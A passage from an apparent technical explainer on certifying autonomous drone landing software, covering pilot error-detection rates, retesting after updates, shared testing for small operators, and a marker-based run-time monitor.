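Until then, the regulator could assume a lower detection rate than the test supports. If pilots in service catch only 80% of the errors, the residual error rate is 0.00008, which is above the allowed rate. Under that assumption, the software could make at most 0.00024 errors per hour, or about one in 8,300 landings, and still pass. Assuming a lower detection rate is a reasonable precaution, but choosing 80% instead of 70% is a judgement, since nobody has measured how far detection for this task drops outside the simulator.

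### Software updates and small operators

An update can invalidate earlier results, as the Oregon crashes show, but the manufacturer doesn't always need to repeat the whole test. If an update changes how the software finds the pad but not what the pilot sees or does, the manufacturer can rerun the 15,000 simulated landings and keep the pilot results. If it changes the display, the alerts or the descent speed, pilots have to repeat the affected trials. An update that makes errors rarer may also make pilots less attentive, so missed errors in service should still be counted after each update.

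The pilot test is expensive because it takes 87 pilots about 20 hours each, or about 1,740 hours in total. Supporting a 99% detection rate for each error would take 897 pilots and nearly 18,000 hours. A small operator could not afford either test, so the manufacturer should run it once for all its customers. Under the FAA's framework, applicants can also develop industry standards together, and the rigour of safety assurance should match the acceptable risk, so a drone that lands in an empty field may not need a pilot test.

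An operator that relies on a shared test still has some responsibility. The approval has to specify the training and workload of the pilots in the test. If an operator gives each pilot three drones instead of one, the measured detection rate no longer applies.

### Designs that rely less on detection

The manufacturer could also reduce the number of errors a pilot has to catch. For example, a second camera could look for a coded marker on the pad and make the drone climb if the whole marker is not visible at 15 metres. This run-time monitor could respond to all three errors, because a van would have no marker, drift would move the marker out of view, and a person on the pad would cover part of it.

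If the monitor stops at least 87.5% of the errors and needless climbs do no harm, the drone meets the allowed rate even if the pilot notices nothing (0.0004 × 0.125 = 0.00005). The pilot then adds a safety margin, and the approval doesn't depend on the pilot's detection rate.

A monitor is also much easier to test than a pilot, because it doesn't become more alert after the first error. The trials still have to differ in light, wind and position, since repeating an identical landing 299 times may produce the same result each time. ASSURE recommends generating monitors automatically from formal specifications to avoid coding errors. If the marker and the second camera stay the same, the monitor may not have to change when the landing software does, so more of its test results would remain valid after an update. If the required detection rate is 99%, a monitor is probably the only affordable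 choice, because running 897 varied simulated landings costs far less than testing 897 pilots.
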